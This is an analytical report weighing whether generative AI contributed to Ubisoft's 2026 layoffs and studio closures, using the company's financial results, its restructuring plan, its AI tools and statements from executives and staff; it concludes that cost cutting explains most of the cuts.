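AI probably didn't cause the cuts. When Ubisoft announced them in June, it was losing money, had recently cancelled several games and had promised investors lower costs, which is enough to explain most of what it did. AI may have added a little to the pressure, because Ubisoft was spending more on it while saving elsewhere. But there is no good evidence that AI had taken over the work of anyone who lost their job.

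### The financial explanation

Ubisoft started shrinking before it had much generative AI that could replace staff. It announced its first savings programme in January 2023, after *Mario + Rabbids: Sparks of Hope* and that year's *Just Dance* sold worse than it had hoped. Its workforce fell from 20,700 in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, to 15,500 in September 2026, according to GamesRadar+'s *Down 1,100 staff in 6 months, Ubisoft dumps its money*.

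The annual figures below are from Ubisoft's May results, and the half-year figures are from its November results. Net bookings are the company's preferred measure of sales, and net debt is what it owes minus the cash it holds.

| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 | April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net bookings | €1,846m | €1,525m | €645m |
| Operating loss | €197m | €1,322m | €189m |
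| Net debt at the end | €885m | €187m | €541m |

EconoTimes' *Ubisoft Reports First-Half Net Bookings Down 16.5% to €644.7 Million* (2026) reported that net bookings in the latest half-year were 16.5% lower than in the same months of 2025, even though the remake *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* helped Ubisoft beat its own second-quarter forecast. The remake's success didn't make up for Ubisoft's thin release schedule.

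The large loss in the year to March 2026 came mostly from a decision in January. Ubisoft (2026) announced that it was cancelling six games, including a long-delayed remake of *Prince of Persia: The Sands of Time*, and delaying seven others. (By May the count was seven cancelled and six delayed, so one of the delayed games had presumably been cancelled.) It also aimed to cut another €200 million from its annual fixed costs over two years. Ubisoft blamed a pickier market for big-budget games, stronger competition among shooters, and rising development costs.

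A publisher usually records the cost of making a game as an asset and writes it off gradually. If it cancels the game, it has to write off the whole amount at once, because the game will never earn anything. Ubisoft put the one-off cost of its cancellations and delays at about €650 million. Without that cost, its loss for the year would have been roughly €400 million on its own adjusted measure.

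Ubisoft had already spent much of the €650 million, so the cash figures are a better guide to how urgently it needed savings. Its free cash flow from April to September 2026 was minus €338 million, meaning it spent that much more than it took in.

#### Tencent and the Creative Houses

Ubisoft could afford this mainly because of Tencent, a Chinese technology company that paid €1.16 billion for a minority stake in a new Ubisoft subsidiary called Vantage Studios. The stake is 26%, according to BetaKit's *Ubisoft Halifax employees “blindsided” by surprise closure one month after unionizing*. Vantage runs *Assassin's Creed*, *Far Cry* and *Rainbow Six*. Shortly before the deal closed, Ubisoft (2025) told investors that the cash would let it reduce its debt. It did, but by September 2026 net debt had almost tripled from its low point in March. Tencent's money gave Ubisoft more time to cut costs,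 but the company still needed to cut them.

Vantage is also one of the Creative Houses, the divisions Ubisoft reorganised itself into under the January plan. There were five until Ubisoft merged two of them in November, as Kleffmann reported. Each house develops, markets and sells its own group of games.

The January plan explains the June cuts in publishing rather well. If each division markets its own games, a central publishing organisation has less to do, and that organisation probably accounted for up to 164 of the 380 jobs. The plan also fits the closure of Belgrade, which mostly worked on other studios' games and would have had less work once Ubisoft was making fewer of them. Ubisoft narrowed Barcelona's work to *Rainbow Six* just as a team there was finishing *Black Flag Resynced* and had no next project.

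Winnipeg is harder to explain this way. The studio worked on Anvil and Snowdrop, according to The Game Business. Ubisoft builds many of its games on these engines, or underlying software, and still needs both. Closing a small office saves rent and management costs as well as salaries, but Ubisoft hasn't said why it chose Winnipeg.

#### Were the cuts bigger than the savings plan required?

Ubisoft's savings target offers a rough way to check whether AI is replacing workers on top of ordinary cost cutting. If it were, the company might be losing more people than the target alone would require.

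Stephen Totilo of the newsletter Game File pointed out that Ubisoft's headcount fell by more than 3,000 as it carried out an earlier €300 million savings plan, according to Aftermath's *Following Layoffs And Cancellations, Ubisoft Announces More Layoffs And Cancellations* (2026). That is about €100,000 in savings per person. Ubisoft still had about €185 million to save when it published its May results, so at the same rate it would need to lose roughly 1,850 more people by March 2028.

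Ubisoft lost about 1,100 jobs between April and September. Adding all the cuts it announced or proposed in October and November brings the total to nearly 1,500. That is a fast pace with more than a year of the programme left, but the total is still below what the target implies, so there are no extra job losses that need AI as an explanation.

Comparing the cuts with the cost target wouldn't reveal AI's role if AI influenced the target itself. Whoever at Ubisoft decided that €1.25 billion a year was enough to run the company may have assumed that AI would let fewer people make each game.

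### What Ubisoft's AI does

Most of the generative AI that Ubisoft has shown publicly adds something to a game. The main exception is Ghostwriter, presented in March 2023, which does a task that writers had been doing by hand.

Ghostwriter drafts "barks", the short lines that background characters shout when something happens near them. A crowd fleeing an explosion needs many versions of the same cry, or players notice the repetition. A writer describes the character and the situation, and the tool drafts pairs of alternatives. The writer chooses one and edits it if necessary, and the choice helps to train the tool. Ubisoft presented this as relieving writers of dull work. A studio using it might also need fewer junior writers, though nobody has reported that it led to any dismissals.

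The NEO characters, from 2024, improvise conversation. A writer gives each character a history and a personality, and a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces its replies during play. This work led to Teammates, an experimental shooter that Ubisoft revealed in late 2025. Players speak to two robot companions, who carry out orders and respond to events in the game, according to Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026). Virginie Mosser, the narrative director of Teammates, has called the technology "a tool first".

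Motherbrain is the Teammates team, now set up as a separate company. Ubisoft wants it to develop characters that remember the player and "AI game masters", software that would steer events in a large game world somewhat like a human game master in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Ubisoft also wants it to serve outside developers. Some of this could eventually reduce the need for designers to script every encounter. But when Gamereactor wrote about Motherbrain in November, there was no date for its technology to appear in a finished game, so the technology can't have replaced anyone's work by June.

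Ubisoft's less visible AI is more relevant to jobs. In May, Ubisoft told investors about smarter bots that support its quality-control teams, who look for bugs, and about early adopters of AI across its production teams. Artists on *Anno 117: Pax Romana* used AI too. After players noticed a loading-screen picture that looked AI-generated, Ubisoft replied that it was a placeholder left in by mistake, and that its artists used AI tools "for iterations, prototyping, and exploration". Ubisoft added that this was the largest team of artists the series had ever had, so on this one game, by the company's account, the use of AI coincided with an increase in artists.

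None of these tools closely matches the known work of the studios that lost jobs in June. The closest match is probably Winnipeg's engine programming, because programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI and any programmer can use a coding assistant without Ubisoft announcing it. Belgrade co-developed several large games. The people at risk in Barcelona had built whole sections of *Black Flag Resynced*, and no tool that Ubisoft has shown could do that work.

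### The case for blaming AI

Ubisoft put AI and cost cutting in the same plan. In January, the company promised studio closures, further restructuring and "accelerated investments behind player-facing Generative AI", meaning AI that players encounter in a game. Nathan Grayson wrote in Aftermath that nobody had asked for this. In June, PC Gamer ended a paragraph on the hundreds of people losing their jobs by noting that Ubisoft was "leaning ever-harder into AI".

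The announcement shows that Ubisoft chose to spend more on AI while cutting elsewhere. It doesn't show that one decision led to the other, because a company reorganising everything at once will announce many changes together. The same plan, for example, also brought back five days a week in the office.

#### Eurofound's entry on Paris

The EU agency Eurofound gives technology a larger role. Its *Ubisoft, Internal restructuring in France* (2026) describes the proposal to cut up to 200 jobs at the Paris headquarters as part of an effort to revitalise the company "amid rapidly accelerating technological changes". Someone arguing that AI caused the cuts could quote this as official support.

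The phrase is weak support because it doesn't name AI and could as easily refer to streaming or mobile games. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer's *Ubisoft hopes 200 employees at its Paris HQ will agree to quit*, Ubisoft gave its new operating model and faster cost reduction as the reasons. The January plan had already limited headquarters to jobs such as strategy, governance and deciding where money goes, and moved other responsibilities to the Creative Houses. The entry also concerns Paris, not any of the three studios affected in June.

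Eurofound's staff name AI when they think it is responsible for job cuts. Eurofound's *Quantic Dream* (2026) reports that the French studio was cutting 115 jobs after the failure of its game *Spellcasters Chronicles* and a shift towards AI-generated content, and describes the cuts as an effort to replace people with generative AI. This suggests that Eurofound's staff had no such claim to record for Ubisoft. But these entries are short summaries of press reports and company websites, and they contain mistakes. For example, the Quantic Dream entry gives an end date for the cuts that is three months before the start date.

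#### Motherbrain and the 166

On 19 November, Ubisoft announced 166 job cuts in Montréal and Québec City. The same day, it announced the creation of Motherbrain in its half-year results. Critics took this to mean that Ubisoft was getting rid of people and buying AI instead. MobileSyrup's *Ubisoft unveils new GenAI subsidiary after laying off nearly 200 Canadians* (2026) has a sarcastic subheading about "AI slop" helping to make games in place of the people who had just been laid off. GamesRadar+ wrote that Ubisoft was dumping its money into generative AI amid mass layoffs. Other articles, such as Shanklin's *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio* (2026), only put the two facts side by side.

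Ubisoft was tactless to announce the job cuts and a project for AI characters on the same day. Workers who were told that morning that there was no project for them could read about the AI project by the evening.

The date is very weak evidence about what caused the cuts. Companies often announce several things alongside their results, so two unrelated decisions could easily be announced on the same day. Ubisoft had trademarked the name Motherbrain in September, and the team had been working on Teammates for more than two years. Turning an existing team into a subsidiary needn't cost much or involve hiring anyone.

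In a statement printed by Gematsu, a Ubisoft spokesperson explained the 166 cuts by saying, "As our portfolio evolves, our production needs are changing." IGN's source gave a similar reason, linking the cuts to cancelled and refocused projects. Gamereactor noted that Ubisoft did not connect the layoffs to Motherbrain.

Even if the critics are right about November, that would be little evidence of what caused the June cuts. Ubisoft closed its Winnipeg and Belgrade studios five months before November, for reasons it had been giving investors since January.

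### What executives and workers have said

Yves Guillemot, Ubisoft's co-founder and chief executive, told the news agency AFP in June 2024 that generative AI would profoundly change how people make and play games, but that its capital costs were a serious hurdle, according to a photo caption in PC Gamer. On an earnings call in November 2025, he compared its importance to the industry's move to 3D graphics. Neither remark is about jobs, though a chief executive with these views could well expect to need fewer people.

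The May results are more informative because investors like to hear that AI is saving money, which gave Ubisoft a reason to say so. In one heading, Ubisoft promises that AI will boost teams' "creativity and efficiency", but it didn't mention AI when it explained how it had cut €118 million from its fixed costs in a year. It cited its own discipline and a favourable exchange rate, and said that future savings would come from careful hiring and targeted restructurings. If AI had already let Ubisoft do without hundreds of people, this would have been the natural place to say so.

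In the published accounts, the workers haven't blamed AI either. Those in Barcelona complained about having no next project. Their union's published demands didn't include limits on AI, as they might have if its members expected software to replace them soon. In France, Vincent Cambedouzou, who represents the video game workers' union STJV at Ubisoft Paris, called the January plan a "disaster" and a conflict that management had started.

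Staff at King told reporters that AI would take over their colleagues' work, so employees can speak up when they see this happening. But only a handful of Ubisoft's employees have been quoted, and hardly any from Belgrade or the publishing organisation. People looking for work or waiting for severance may also prefer not to say publicly why Ubisoft no longer needed them.

### The four meanings applied to June

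A job cut can be called "AI-linked" because AI does the work, because the employer wants to spend the money on AI, because the employer expects AI to help later, or because mentioning AI makes an ordinary cut sound better.

The last of these is easy to rule out. Ubisoft cited simpler operations, lower costs and portfolio reviews in its message to staff, and the text Insider Gaming published contains nothing about AI or automation. For the same reason, the June cuts don't count as AI-attributed.

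Ubisoft may have had reasons not to mention AI. About half of the developers in the 2026 Game Developers Conference survey thought generative AI was bad for the industry, and Ubisoft would have faced a stronger backlash if it had told staff it was cutting their jobs to make way for the technology. The message is therefore only modest evidence of why Ubisoft made the cuts. The reasons it gave are more credible because they match what the company had told investors in January, when it was willing to talk about AI.

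There is no sign, in Ubisoft's announcements or from the staff, that AI took over anyone's work at the three studios. If it did replace anyone, that most likely happened in the publishing organisation. Goldman's economists found some of the clearest effects of AI in marketing and customer service jobs. Ubisoft also released the least information about the publishing cuts, with no breakdown and no job titles in the San Francisco filing, so a few people there could have lost work to AI without anyone outside noticing. The new divisions are still a simpler explanation for cutting so many publishing jobs at once.

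It is harder to test whether expectations about AI contributed to the cuts. A manager who thinks coding tools will be much better in two years might worry less about losing 65 people in Winnipeg. Ubisoft has told investors that AI can help it manage the growing complexity of making games, which is close to saying that it hopes to make them with less labour. But it has never publicly connected that hope to a studio closure. The internal forecasts behind the €1.25 billion target would probably show whether AI had a real part in the cuts, depending on whether they assume smaller teams because of AI or fewer games.

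The strongest case that AI had some influence on the cuts is financial. Ubisoft's definition of fixed costs includes cash spending on research and development, apart from some royalties. An AI developer's salary would normally count towards the same €1.25 billion limit as an engine programmer's, so every extra euro spent on AI makes the target slightly harder to reach. The January plan also lists game engines and "GenAI initiatives" together among the company's central services, so the same executives may have been weighing one against the other.

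How much this mattered depends on the size of Ubisoft's AI budget. The company hasn't published that figure, or a budget or headcount for Motherbrain. As an illustration, 100 people working on generative AI at the company's average fixed cost of about €86,000 each would cost nearly €9 million a year, before computing power. That is about a quarter of the €33 million that the June cuts might save, and less than 5% of the €185 million that Ubisoft still had to find in May. On those numbers, cancelling all the AI work might have saved some jobs, perhaps even a studio the size of Ubisoft Winnipeg, but Ubisoft would still have needed most of the cuts. If it is spending ten times as much, the critics have a much stronger case.
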